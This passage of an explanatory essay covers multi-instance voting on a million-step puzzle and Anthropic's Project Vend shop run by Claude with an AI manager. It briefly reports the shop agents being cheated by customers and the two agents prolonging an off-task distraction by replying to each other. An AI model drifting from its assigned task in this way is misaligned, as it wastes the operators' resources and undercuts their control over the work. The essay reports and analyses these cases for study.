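| 1 in 10 | 8 votes | 97.6% |

The required lead grows slowly with the length of the task. At an error rate of 1 in 1,000, a billion-step task would need a lead of only four. But the steps must stay small, because instances that plan many moves at once rarely agree on all of them. By the researchers' formula, if each instance errs on 1 percent of moves, giving it 100 moves at a time would roughly double the expected cost, and giving it 1,000 would multiply the cost by about 17,000.

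The real system completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error. This is compatible with Fortuna and Bertalanič's finding that thirty copies of a model are worth little more than one independent vote, because copies answering a hard question often share a misconception, whereas most of the model's errors on individual steps here were random slips. When the researchers ran the model twice on 10,000 sample steps, it never got the same step wrong both times. A few steps in the full run were harder, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. Wrong answers also coincided more often than chance would predict, though less often once the researchers discarded long and badly formatted answers.

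This method benefits from a known procedure. The strategy determines exactly one correct move in each position, so the votes are easy to compare and the researchers could measure the error rate in advance. The next instance needs to know only the position of the disks. Minecraft planning is also sequential, but there the members had to summarize their work for each other on a small budget, while the puzzle system could use more than three million answers.

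Most work in a company has no such procedure. An insurer could probably use the method to check that claims forms are complete, but a vote on whether to leave a flood-prone district would repeat any misconception that the copies share. People, not the instances, also divided up the puzzle and discovered the strategy. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this when they distinguish carrying out a plan from having the insight to make one. The system kept to its goal for a million steps, but by the standard Pettit set with his robot, it is closer to an alarm clock, because it would have no plan if someone changed the rules of the puzzle.

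### A shop with a chief executive

An AI can't run a business by following one fixed strategy copied into every prompt. In Project Vend, Anthropic and the AI safety company Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for checkout. The instance, named Claudius, had to keep the shop stocked, set prices and avoid bankruptcy. Anthropic writes that this first phase, with one agent in charge of everything, didn't work financially.

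For the second phase, the company gave Claudius a manager, an AI chief executive named Seymour Cash, to put it under more pressure to perform. Cash had a tool for setting objectives and tracking results, and The Decoder reports that it also had to approve strategies. According to The Decoder, the business, which had expanded to New York and London, became profitable and mostly stopped having weekly losses.

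The trial can't show that the manager caused the improvement, because Anthropic also switched to the newer Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 and gave Claudius better tools. One tool let it collect payment before ordering goods, which made it harder for customers to cheat. Requiring customers to pay first would protect the shop even if Claudius and Cash were both too trusting.

Profit is also an imperfect measure of how well the agents kept to their purpose. According to The Decoder's headline, the shop made money "while debating eternal transcendence". A person running a shop can get distracted too, but two agents can prolong a distraction by replying to each other. A better test would be to run several shops with the same model and tools, give only some of them a manager, and compare their pricing decisions as well as their profits.
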